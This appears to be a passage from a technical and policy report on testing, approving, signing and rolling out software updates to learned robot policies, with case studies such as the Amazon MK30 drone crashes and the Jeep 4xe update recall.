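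Flips are harder to avoid when the new model also has to learn new categories. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus to the new categories' scores during training and removes it afterwards. The model has to learn to favor the correct old category by a wider margin to overcome the bonus, so it is less likely to mistake old categories for new ones later. Together with a form of focal distillation, this reduced flips on ImageNet from 9.15% to about 6%. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) blends the weights of the old and new models instead.

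These methods were developed for classifiers and other models whose examples have one right answer, so the claim that they apply to robots is an inference. A robot can reach a box by many good routes, and forcing a new policy to copy the old one's movements may preserve its faults as well as its skills.

In robot experiments, gains in average success have already hidden losses on some tasks. With policy updates, ROBO-COP averaged 73.8% success across ten simulated tasks, compared with 64.8% for the same system without updates. But on the three tasks that the original policy could do alone, it succeeded 80.0% of the time with updates (120 of 150 trials) and 89.3% without them (134 of 150).

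ROBO-COP tests each new policy for regressions during normal work and rejects it if overall success falls too far or if a skill from an earlier update gets worse. It rejected 5 of 12 candidates, and retraining on a fixed schedule without these checks raised average success by only one point. However, the skill check does not cover everything the original policy could do, which may explain part of the loss. Testing candidates during normal work would also be hard to justify near people.

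Some apparent flips happen by chance. If two identical policies each succeed 95% of the time on every scene, running each once on 1,000 scenes will produce about 48 negative flips, where the first policy succeeds and the second fails. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes a system that runs an apparently lost case twice more before counting it as lost. If all three runs have to fail, a scene with 95% success will wrongly count as lost only once in 8,000 cases. But if success on a scene has fallen to 50%, the rule will miss the drop seven times in eight. This rule is reasonable for dropped boxes, but one confirmed failure near a person's forearm should be enough to hold back a release.

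### How many trials a comparison takes

The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of trials needed for each policy:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false difference to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling a 90% success rate from 95% takes about 430 trials per policy. At three minutes per trial, including resetting the scene, the 860 trials take 43 hours. Telling 99% from 99.5% takes about 4,700 trials per policy, so comparisons take longer as robots improve.

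Published tests on real robots are usually much smaller. When Zhang and colleagues forced an update that ROBO-COP had decided against, the robot succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 without the update. They conclude that this confirms waiting was right, but with 20 trials each, two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about three times in ten.

As with incident counts, a sequential test lets evaluators stop early when the difference is large. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one for robot policies, called STEP. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false result, such as 5%. STEP spreads that risk evenly over the trials. For every possible pair of success counts, it calculates in advance whether to declare one policy better or continue, so that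 early stopping is as likely as the risk limit allows.

In one experiment, a policy with little training folded a towel in 56% of trials, and one with more training in 92%. Snyder and colleagues ran 50 trials of each, but STEP, a sequential test, would have needed only 19 to detect the difference. Across their experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests.

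STEP saves far fewer trials when the policies have similar success rates. On a task of putting a carrot on a plate, two comparisons were still undecided after 100 trials per policy, one between success rates of 59% and 68% and the other between 68% and 76%. Snyder and colleagues estimate that gaps of this size would need a limit of about 500 trials.

An undecided result does not mean that the new version is as good as the old one. To rule out a regression, a maker has to choose the largest drop in success rate it will accept and test whether the true drop is smaller. If both versions succeed 95% of the time, ruling out a drop of more than one percentage point takes about 5,900 trials of each version (for a test with a 5% risk of missing a larger drop and an 80% chance of passing the new version). Few makers could run that many trials on real robots every four weeks.

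### Shared test sites and learned simulators

Institutions can get more trials by sharing the work. In *RoboArena*, a 2025 project by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, evaluators at seven academic institutions use the same type of robot arm. The evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes, run two policies without knowing which is which, and record which did better. The project compared seven policies in more than 600 such tests and found that its ranking was more accurate than those from conventional tests at one site. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so each pair averaged about 29 tests. That many tests can distinguish policies of clearly different quality, but probably not two successive versions of the same policy.

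A learned world simulator replaces the real scene with a video model. The model takes the current camera images and the policy's proposed movement, then generates the images the cameras would record next. The policy uses those images to propose its next movement, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can start the old and new versions of the policy from the same scene thousands of times, which makes negative flips easy to count. They can also put a simulated child in front of the arm without endangering anyone.

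Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checked such a simulator against more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would generally do better. A correct ranking is useful for choosing candidates, but it does not guarantee correct failure rates. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 93% and 96% of the time on real robots, and a simulator predicts 60%, 65% and 70%. The two sets of figures are perfectly correlated, yet the simulator overstates the best policy's failures more than sevenfold. Generated video may also get contact wrong, such as by showing a firm grip where a real box would slip. A safety claim therefore needs real trials, especially of the scenes that flipped.

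### Versions, hardware revisions and sites

A policy that passes on one robot may fail on another with a different wrist or camera. Suppose that after a few years the example fleet has three hardware revisions in 40 warehouses, and the maker supports both the current software version and the previous one, in case it has to roll back. That makes 2 × 3 × 40 = 240 combinations. At 430 trials each, a full test would take about 103,000 trials, or 5,160 hours at three minutes per trial, and a new version arrives every four weeks.

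The maker can group the warehouses by floor, shelving and lighting. With five types of site, the number of combinations falls to 30. Pairwise testing, which covers every pair of conditions but not every combination, can reduce this to 15. The maker has to keep robots of each revision for these tests, including some worn ones.

Pairwise testing works well if faults depend on one or two conditions, but it can miss a fault that requires three at once. Two Amazon delivery drones apparently crashed because of such a fault.

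### The MK30 crashes

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed during tests at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to DroneXL (2025), the first dropped a package at a dummy house, climbed to 217 feet, cut the power to its six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, the second cut its power 183 feet above a taxiway and also fell. The crash record lists no injuries.

The drones measured altitude with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. A software update had made the lidar more sensitive, and in rain it falsely indicated that the drones had landed, as DroneDJ (2025) reports. The software then shut down the propellers, as it should after a real landing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as "An improper altitude indication from a recent software update",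 which led to a loss of engine power.

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a mechanical backup. Two metal prongs under the drone, called squat switches, were pushed in when it touched the ground. According to an anonymous source in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the MK27's software confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. A false lidar reading in the air would therefore not have been enough to confirm a landing. Amazon removed the switches when it designed the MK30. The NTSB's probable cause mentions only the update, so the claim that removing the switches mattered is an inference from the two-of-three rule.

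If that account is right, the crashes required the new software, a drone without switches, and rain together. Each condition has two options, which makes eight combinations, and four well-chosen tests can cover every pair of options but still miss the combination that failed. Testing by broad weather category might also have missed it, because the NTSB record classes the weather as visual conditions, meaning visibility was good enough to fly by sight.

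The NTSB did not attribute the crashes to a learned policy, but general-purpose robots present the same testing problem because they also combine frequent updates with several hardware revisions. An independent sensor in the safety-rated layer would offer protection similar to the squat switches, provided the same update could not alter it.

Amazon paused its commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 and changed the software. It said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause, according to a Bloomberg report quoted on Slashdot. Deliveries resumed after about two months.

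In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane within minutes. In Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argues that this points to a systemic problem. The collisions do not prove a software fault, but machines running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions. Laboratory tests will not find every such mistake, so makers also release new versions to a small part of the fleet first.

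## When a changed robot needs new approval

A maker that has finished testing a new version may still need permission to release it, depending on the product and the country. The US medical device regulator can approve a list of future changes together with the original product. Under UN vehicle rules, authorities audit the maker's process for handling updates. US car makers need no permission. The EU's machinery law, which applies from January 2027, sets few requirements for updates that the maker planned in advance, and it does not specify how detailed the plan has to be.

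### Why neither simple rule works

An approval covers a machine as its maker described it at the time. If every change needed a new approval and each review took 90 days, the maker of the example fleet would have three newer versions waiting by the time the first one passed. Corrections would be delayed too, so a fault that occurs 20 times a year across the fleet would occur about five more times during the review.

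Regulators have to decide which changes to a robot require a new approval, and who makes that judgment for each update. Without new approvals, the original approval would soon describe software that no robot runs.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of a medical device sets out which changes it intends to make after approval and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make a listed change without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022.

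The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued as final guidance in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The August 2025 edition recommends the same three parts.

The description of modifications should list a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use. The description also states how often updates are expected, whether software or people will apply them, and whether every device will receive the same change.

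The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

- **Data management:** how the maker collects and labels new data, and how it keeps test data away from training. Test data should generally come from different sites.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining.
- **Performance evaluation:** the tests, the statistical methods and the pass marks, all fixed in advance. If a version fails because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
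- **Update procedures:** how the maker installs the update, informs users and monitors the results. The FDA also suggests considering when to return devices to an earlier version.

The evaluation should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a robot maker compared each version only with the previous one and allowed its success rate to be up to two percentage points lower, a year of releases every four weeks (13 in total) could lower the rate by 26 points without breaking the rule. Comparing with the original prevents this slow decline, and comparing with the previous version protects improvements made since the original.

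The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. For a robot, a faster arm and heavier boxes might each be acceptable, but together they would make a collision much more harmful.

If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court order against the maker.

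### One change inside a plan and one outside it

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is software that monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

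The guidance leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two points. The maker retrains the model, and false alarms fall significantly. If the tests show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 88.5%, the maker can release the new version without asking the FDA. If they show only that it is at least 87.5%, the maker can't release it under the plan, even if it prevents many false alarms.

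In a second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. That requires a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A robot maker could easily face the same situation, for example if a policy trained to put boxes on shelves also learned to hand them to people.

A change listed in the plan can also need a new submission if the maker doesn't carry it out as the plan describes. In the guidance's ventilator example, the maker retrains its software for patients with a particular condition, as planned, but has to determine the right answers by a different method than the plan specified, so it needs a new submission.

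It is less clear how well these plans work in practice. The FDA reports strong interest in them but does not report how many authorised devices have one, or how devices perform after changes made under a plan. It recommends that public device summaries describe the plan, so outsiders could count the plans. The changes are harder to count because makers record them in their own quality files, and the FDA may not receive a summary until the maker next submits the device for review.

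The method would suit robots, but no US agency approves warehouse robots before sale, so their makers have nobody to submit a plan to. A customer or insurer could ask for a plan in a contract.

### Auditing the update process for vehicles

In countries that use type approval, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation 156, which entered into force on 22 January 2021 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021), extends this system to software updates. Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, describes the aim as ensuring that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its approval.

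itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that the regulation has two levels, which a maker must pass separately. One concerns the company. The maker needs an audited software update management system, a set of procedures for controlling updates throughout a vehicle's life. The other concerns the vehicle type. The maker must be able to prove which software version runs on which type and whether an update affects the approval.

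Makers keep track with a software identification number, or RXSWIN, which UL Solutions describes as an identifier that the maker defines and an inspector can read from the vehicle. It represents the software relevant to approval under a particular UN regulation, such as Regulation 79 on steering. An update to the music player doesn't affect the steering approval, but one that changes how the car steers may require the authority to extend the approval or issue a new one. The number changes only with the second kind of update, so two cars with the same number can run different software.

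The maker first judges whether each update needs new approval, and the authority checks that the maker has a sound procedure for deciding. This is much faster than reviewing every release, but a mistake may go unnoticed until an audit or an accident. Learned policies also make the judgment harder. If one network steers, brakes and reads signs, retraining it to read signs better may also change how it steers, so the maker has to test the update before assuming that any approval is unaffected. This is an inference from how such networks learn.

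Some details remain unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* gives an interpretation in which updates to registered vehicles require a number for every regulation the maker assesses, unless it plans no updates in that area. In May 2026, a UN group was still discussing how approvals remain valid over time, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The requirement has also spread beyond cars. Haldex's *What is R156?* lists EU start dates of July 2024 for new types of trailer and July 2026 for newly registered trailers.

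The United States has no type approval for cars. Makers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and need no federal permission to update them, as long as the vehicles still comply. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. Makers can therefore correct problems quickly, but nobody outside the company has to examine a doubtful change before its release. Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less prominent in 2024, and NHTSA asked about the change in July 2026.

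China combines filing with approval. Its industry ministry set up a filing system in 2022 that sorts over-the-air vehicle updates by their effect. A maker can release a minor update once it has filed it. An update that affects safety or other approved characteristics needs supporting evidence, and one that changes automated driving functions needs the ministry's approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision of updates, and a mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. China's approach puts the most scrutiny on the changes most likely to matter, but it depends on makers classifying each update correctly.

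### Substantial modification under the EU Machinery Regulation

Most robots sold in Europe, including warehouse robots, come under European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the legal duties of its manufacturer and must assess it again. (The rule exempts private individuals who modify a machine for their own use.)

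A change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

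The table applies this definition to the example robots. The results are a reading of the text, since no court has yet applied it.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The maker releases a new policy version every four weeks, as its technical documents planned | No, because the maker planned it |
| A warehouse installs another company's policy that swings the arm wider, then adds a scanner and modifies the safety controls to match | Yes, and the warehouse becomes the manufacturer in law |
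| A warehouse installs another company's policy that recognises hands less reliably but needs no new guards | Probably not, even though the risk has risen |
| A warehouse fits a longer arm and has to add ballast so that the robot doesn't tip over | Yes, if the maker did not plan for it |

The third row shows a weakness in the definition, which suits machines where guards and stronger parts control the dangers. A worse policy can make a robot more dangerous without creating a need for either.

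The first row leaves a different gap, because the European Union does not specify how detailed a maker's plan must be for an update to count as planned. A sentence announcing regular improvements might be enough, whereas the FDA would expect a list of changes with tests and pass marks. The maker is left to judge its own update, though it must take account of design changes in the robots it continues to produce, and correct, withdraw or recall any robot it has reason to believe does not comply.

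### When a learned component needs an outside assessor

Under the Machinery Regulation, makers assess most machines themselves. But a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

This requirement probably would not apply to the example robots, because their learned policy performs no official safety function. Agility's Digit 5 does rely on AI to detect people, so whether it needs an outside assessor may depend on what "self-evolving" means.

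The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term. A narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning while they work. A broad reading also covers networks that learned their behaviour in training and then stayed fixed. Most current robot policies would fall only under the broad reading. Intertek warns that the regulation's meaning extends well beyond what many technologists would assume, so a maker that relies on the narrow reading is taking a risk.

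A maker that needs a notified body can have it examine a representative machine, examine each machine individually, or audit the company's whole quality system. The last option is closest to Regulation 156 and would probably suit frequent releases best.

The European Union regulation also requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to keep evidence of any change to it. Makers must enable a log of safety software versions that lasts for five years after each upload. This may be too short for a robot that works for ten years. If a version uploaded in the second year caused harsh stops that weakened the joints, as one of Universal Robots' versions did, the log might no longer show that version when a joint broke in the eighth year.

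### The AI Act after its amendment

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, has a rule much like the FDA's. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But for systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

That rule will not apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved machinery into a part of the Act where the technical duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly. In principle, makers will not need a separate AI assessment, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation.

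The European Commission must instead write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that these additions must apply from 2 August 2028. The current timetable is therefore:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for stand-alone systems |
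| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, and the AI additions to the Machinery Regulation |

The example fleet would go through 20 policy versions between the first date and the last. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. Makers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but a standard can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The standards are also late. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

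The objection has merit, but the gap is only partial. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on control systems and self-evolving behaviour apply from the first date. Until 2028, however, no machinery rule explicitly covers how to plan changes to a learned system.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the European Union excludes systems intended only for automation or better performance. SRD Rechtsanwälte note that a system may still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. This could include a policy that moves boxes with an arm working beside people, even though that task seems like automation. The Commission's decision on this for machinery will determine whether the future rules cover most learned policies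 or only those that detect people.

### A change plan for the example fleet

The table adapts the FDA's three parts to the 1,000 warehouse robots. Its figures are illustrative.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Limits that no update may alter | Boxes up to 15 kg, in warehouses closed to the public. Base speed up to 1.5 m/s. Arm speed up to 0.25 m/s when the scanner detects anything within reach. No policy update may change the safety computer's software. |
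| Description of modifications | Retraining every four weeks for the same tasks. New types of box and flooring. Replacement cameras that meet a fixed specification. |
| Data and retraining | Test scenes come from warehouses that supply no training data. Each round of training includes stored examples of old tasks. |
| Evaluation | The success rate may be at most two points below those of the original and the latest version. No contact in 300 staged scenes with a dummy arm reaching between shelves. Repeated tests on each hardware revision. |
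| Update procedures | Release in stages. The scanner counts close approaches, and the maker returns robots to the previous version if the count passes a preset threshold. |
| Impact assessment | The effect of each change alone and of all changes together, including wear on the joints. |
| Changes that need a new assessment | Higher speeds, heavier loads, handing objects to people, public sites, or learning by individual robots. |

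If the success rate is 95%, ruling out a drop of two percentage points takes about 1,470 trials of each version. Testing the new, latest and original versions would take about 4,400 trials, which ten test robots could finish in 22 hours at three minutes per trial. But with tests of this size, a new version that is exactly as good as the old ones has a one in five chance of failing each comparison. The maker would have to accept holding back roughly three to five good versions a year, or run more trials.

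Even if none of the 300 scenes with a dummy arm ends in contact, the true contact rate could be as high as 1%. Across a large fleet, people might reach between shelves thousands of times a day, so the plan also has to rely on the robot arm's low speed to make any contact harmless.

In Europe, the maker could put this plan in its technical documents as evidence that it foresaw the updates. It must keep those documents for at least ten years after selling a robot.

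### Whether a general-purpose policy can have a plan

The main objection to change plans for robots is that nobody can list in advance how a general-purpose policy will change. Retraining may alter billions of weights at once, and the maker may not know what a new version can do until after training it.

However, the FDA does not ask for a list of altered weights. The plan for the patient monitor allows retraining on more data of the same kind if the retrained model passes the agreed tests. This works well because the monitor only sounds an alarm, and two figures are enough to measure how well it does so. A robot arm can hurt people in too many ways for two figures to cover.

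Supporters of change plans can reply that the maker should set limits on what the robot does instead of listing how the policy will change. EU law already does this in part, by requiring control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep a machine within its "defined task and movement space". The FDA likewise suggests limits on how far automatic updates may go.

This answers the objection for speed, force and space, because the safety-rated layer can enforce those limits on every version.

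Limits on tasks are much harder to enforce than limits on speed, force and space. A robot can stay within all three and still leave a heavy box with one end hanging over the edge of a high shelf, where it may fall on somebody an hour later. In a home, a slow and gentle robot could leave a hot pan within a toddler's reach. Preventing such mistakes requires software that interprets the scene, and that software would itself be learned and change with updates.

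A warehouse operator can reduce the problem by using a gripper that holds only boxes and replacing free-text instructions with a fixed menu. But these restrictions remove much of the generality that makes such a policy worth buying. A change plan can therefore rely mostly on fixed limits when the robot has a narrow job, but a household robot's plan would depend much more on tests.

### Robots that learn individually

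Version-based approval depends on robots with the same hardware and software version behaving alike, which they stop doing if they learn separately. Suppose each example robot adjusts its own weights every night using data from the day's work. After a week, the fleet runs 1,000 different policies, although every robot may still report the version the maker installed.

Testing all 1,000 robots' policies with 1,470 trials each would take about 73,500 hours, and the results would be out of date by the next morning. Incident counts would also be less informative. A robot that learned a dangerous habit would accumulate only 154 hours of exposure in four weeks, and the other 999 robots' records would provide little evidence about it.

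The FDA allows changes that differ between sites. In its ventilator example, the maker retrains the software to suit particular hospitals and checks the results against patients' outcomes before installing it. A robot maker could perhaps do the same for 40 warehouses a few times a year, but not for 1,000 robots every night. The European Union is stricter about changes that a machine makes to itself. A machine's control system must prevent the machine from modifying its own settings or rules, including while it learns, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. To rely on each robot learning on its own, a maker would need evidence about every policy that a robot might reach, which current tests can't provide.

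The simplest alternative is to learn from the whole fleet but release one version. Robots send their experience to the maker, which retrains the policy, tests it and sends the new version to every robot. Physical Intelligence's experiments with laundry and espresso used central retraining like this. Improvements take longer, and customers have to let camera images leave the building, but a version number still identifies one policy.

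A maker can also let each robot adjust a few settings within fixed bounds, such as correcting its camera angle by up to 2 degrees. The maker can test the policy at both extremes and several points between them, then treat the whole range as one version. This would work for calibration but not for learning new skills.

A robot with frozen weights can still change its behaviour if it has a memory. Some systems can store notes or images from earlier tasks and later give them to the policy as input. A checksum of the weights would not detect the resulting change. An approval for such a robot would have to cover what it may store and for how long, and inspectors would need to be able to read or clear the memory.

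## Delivering updates, staging them and reversing them

Once a new version has passed its tests, the maker has to install it on 1,000 working robots. An over-the-air update, meaning new software sent over a network, can fail during installation, an hour later on the road, or months later in conditions nobody tested. Makers limit the damage by updating a few robots first and keeping the old version ready. Updating in stages catches frequent faults well but is less likely to catch rare ones. Returning to the old version is often the fastest remedy, but only if that version still suits the machine.

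### From the maker's server to the robot

A careful update of one of the example robots has seven steps:

1. **Build.** The maker packs the policy's weights, the control software and their settings into one file. The numbers that scale each joint's movements have to travel with the weights.
2. **Sign.** The maker computes a hash, a checksum so long that nobody can make another file match it, and signs it with a secret key. The robot holds a matching public key, so it can detect a forged or damaged file.
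3. **Check the hardware.** The robot compares its own wrist, cameras and safety computer with the list of revisions the file supports.
4. **Download.** The robot's storage has two partitions. It keeps working from one while the file arrives in the other.
5. **Install in a safe state.** The robot waits until it is on its charging dock with an empty gripper, a lowered arm and enough battery. It then restarts from the second partition.
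6. **Self-test.** With nobody nearby, the robot runs its scripted joint routine. It also feeds a set of stored images through the policy, with the random seed fixed, and compares the planned movements with those the maker recorded.
7. **Confirm or revert.** If the tests pass within a few minutes, the robot marks the new version as good. If the software crashes or hangs, a small start-up program goes back to the first partition without waiting for instructions.

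A robot with several computers has to switch all of them or none, since the new arm software may not work with the old base software. The safe state in step 5 is different for a balancing humanoid, which has to sit down or hang from a stand before it restarts.

Learned policies are also large files. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Sending it separately to each of the 25 robots in one warehouse over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take almost eight hours. If a local server downloads the file once and passes it on to the robots, the outside connection is busy for only about 19 minutes.

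### How Uptane divides the signing keys

If a single key signs every update, anyone who steals it could install any software on every robot. Uptane, an open standard for updating vehicles, divides signing among several roles with separate keys, so one stolen key does not necessarily endanger the whole system.

The standard uses two servers. The image repository holds every approved file, and the maker keeps its most important keys offline. The director repository assigns files to machines, so its keys have to be online, where they are easier to steal. A machine that performs the full check installs a file only if both repositories describe the same one.

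Each repository has four roles. Targets signs descriptions of the files, including their hashes. Snapshot signs a list of the descriptions that belong together, so that an attacker can't combine old and new ones. Timestamp signs a short, frequently renewed note showing whether anything has changed. Root lists the valid keys for the other roles and can replace a stolen key.

| What a thief steals | What the thief could do | What still protects the fleet |
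|---|---|---|
| A Timestamp key | Help to hide a new update for a while | The key cannot approve software |
| All the director's keys | Assign robots a genuine but unsuitable version | The image repository has not approved the thief's own software |
| The image repository's Targets key | Sign malicious software | The director does not assign it to any robot |
| One Root key | Nothing, if the maker requires two Root signatures | The other Root keys |

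Uptane also lets small computers do a shorter check, in which they verify only the director's signature and rely on the main computer for the rest. An attacker who has the director's keys and controls the main computer could then install malicious software on the small computers. The safety computer in the example robot should therefore do the full check itself. This recommendation is an inference from Uptane's design, because the standard was written for road vehicles.

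Blocking an update is also an attack, and Uptane lists it as a threat. This attack leaves a known fault uncorrected while the owner believes the robot is up to date.

### Unitree's setup channel

Signing updates does not protect a robot if attackers can take control of it another way. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth link for connecting Unitree's robots to Wi-Fi. The flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, which all had the same built-in secret. Anyone who knew the secret and was within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot's main computer, and the compromised robot could then attack others nearby.

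The researchers said they contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. After they published, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon.

That remedy can fail, because an attacker who fully controls a robot's computer can stop it from installing the correction or make it report a version it is not running. An owner who suspects an attack may have to reinstall the software by cable. Makers can prevent much of this by giving each robot its own secret and allowing setup only after somebody presses a button on the machine. The safety-rated layer would still limit speed and force during an attack, as long as neither the setup link nor the main computer can change its settings.

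### How many robots to update first

A signature shows who approved a version, not whether it works. In a staged rollout, the maker releases the version to a small part of the fleet and widens the release in steps. If a fault occurs on average once in M hours, the chance that it appears at least once while N robots run for h hours each is

P = 1 − e<sup>−Nh/M</sup>

Ten robots running 40 hours each, about a week's work, accumulate 400 hours. In that time, a fault that occurs on average once per 1,000 hours has a 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup> = 33% chance of appearing at least once. With 100 robots, the chance is 98%.

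| Robots updated for one week | Total hours | Chance of seeing a fault that occurs once per 1,000 hours | Once per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 98% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | almost 100% | 33% |

If the maker updated all 1,000 robots at once, the more frequent fault would occur about 40 times in the first week. If it instead spent a week at each stage and stopped at the end of any week in which the fault appeared, the fault would occur between three and four times on average. Stopping at the first occurrence would be better still, but someone would have to recognise the fault as new, and a box dropped because of it looks like any other dropped box.

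Staging is therefore better at finding new kinds of fault than at measuring changes in how often known ones occur. The earlier test for a doubling of close approaches needs 9,000 hours, which would take 100 robots more than two weeks.

If the new version corrects a fault, staging it leaves the old fault in some robots for longer. For a fault that happens 20 times a year across the fleet, two weeks of staging allow a little under one extra occurrence, which is far fewer than 40 occurrences of an unknown fault. If attackers are already using a security hole, or if the old fault could kill somebody, the maker may have to release faster or keep the robots parked while the stages run.

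### What a staged rollout misses

The formula assumes that every hour on every robot is equally likely to reveal the fault, but many faults depend on the location, the season or how many robots have been updated.

If the maker picks 100 of the 1,000 robots at random, it will miss about three of the 40 warehouses, so a fault caused by one site's mirrored floor could easily go undetected. Picking two or three robots at random within each warehouse covers every site and still allows a fair comparison between versions.

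Changing which robots receive an update first does not help catch seasonal faults. Suppose a version released in May introduces a weakness to low sunlight, and every later version inherits it. Each release passes its stages until December, when the sun shines straight through the loading doors and the whole fleet has the fault. The maker can look for the weakness earlier by testing with stored winter images or lighting that imitates low sun, but extending the May rollout by a week would not reveal it. Likewise, a fault that appears only after 30 days without a restart cannot show up in a one-week stage, however many robots take part.

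Some faults appear only when several updated robots work together. Two robots running the new version might each wait for the other at a crossing, where a robot running the old version would have driven on. When one robot in ten has the update, only about 1% of meetings involve two updated robots. The maker should therefore update every robot in one warehouse before updating the rest of the fleet. This would still miss faults in services that all 40 warehouses share.

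### The Jeep 4xe update

On 10 October 2025, owners of Jeep 4xe plug-in hybrids began receiving an update for the telematics box, the module that exchanges data with the manufacturer. The Stack's *Jeep software update bricks vehicles, leaves owners stranded* reports that the manufacturer cancelled the update the same day, but some owners had already installed it, and their vehicles lost drive power.

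According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the update could interrupt communication between the telematics box and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could then reset while the vehicle was moving. The maker, FCA US, used its update records to identify 24,238 Wranglers that might be affected. As of 15 October, it knew of no accidents or injuries.

Slashdot's *Software Update Bricks Some Jeep 4xe Hybrids Over the Weekend*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that the failure seemed to occur later, during driving, so a self-test after installation might well have passed. The recall report lists no warning to drivers, but The Truth About Cars' *Jeep Models Crippled By Buggy Software Update* describes a series of warnings before most of the failures.

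On 14 October, NHTSA told the company that it had received more than 200 complaints, equal to about 0.8% of the affected vehicles. At that rate, a first stage of 5%, or roughly 1,200 Jeeps, would have produced about ten complaints in the same four days. Automatic reports of processor resets would probably have revealed the fault sooner, since many drivers never complain to a regulator.

The case also shows the risk of judging an update by the part it changes. A maker deciding whether an update affects a vehicle's approval, as UN Regulation 156 requires elsewhere, might easily class a telematics box as harmless. A robot's Wi-Fi module deserves the same suspicion if it can send messages to the motor controllers. The lesson applies directly to robots because it concerns communication between computers and does not depend on how either one was programmed.

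FCA US first tried to undo the change with a second update, which restored the previous software, according to The Drive's *Jeep Wrangler 4xe owners still waiting for answers* (2025). But owners could not tell from the dashboard screen which version they had. The second update also needed good mobile coverage, which a Jeep stranded on a mountain road may not have. A vehicle that kept the old version on a spare partition could have gone back to it without a signal.

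The company told NHTSA that it had stopped the loss of power with "an update to the backend policy", apparently a change on its own servers, but it did not treat this as the final repair. FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) told dealers on 23 October to stop selling the affected vehicles, and the remedy was still under development when the company mailed interim letters on 20 November.

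### When the old version no longer fits

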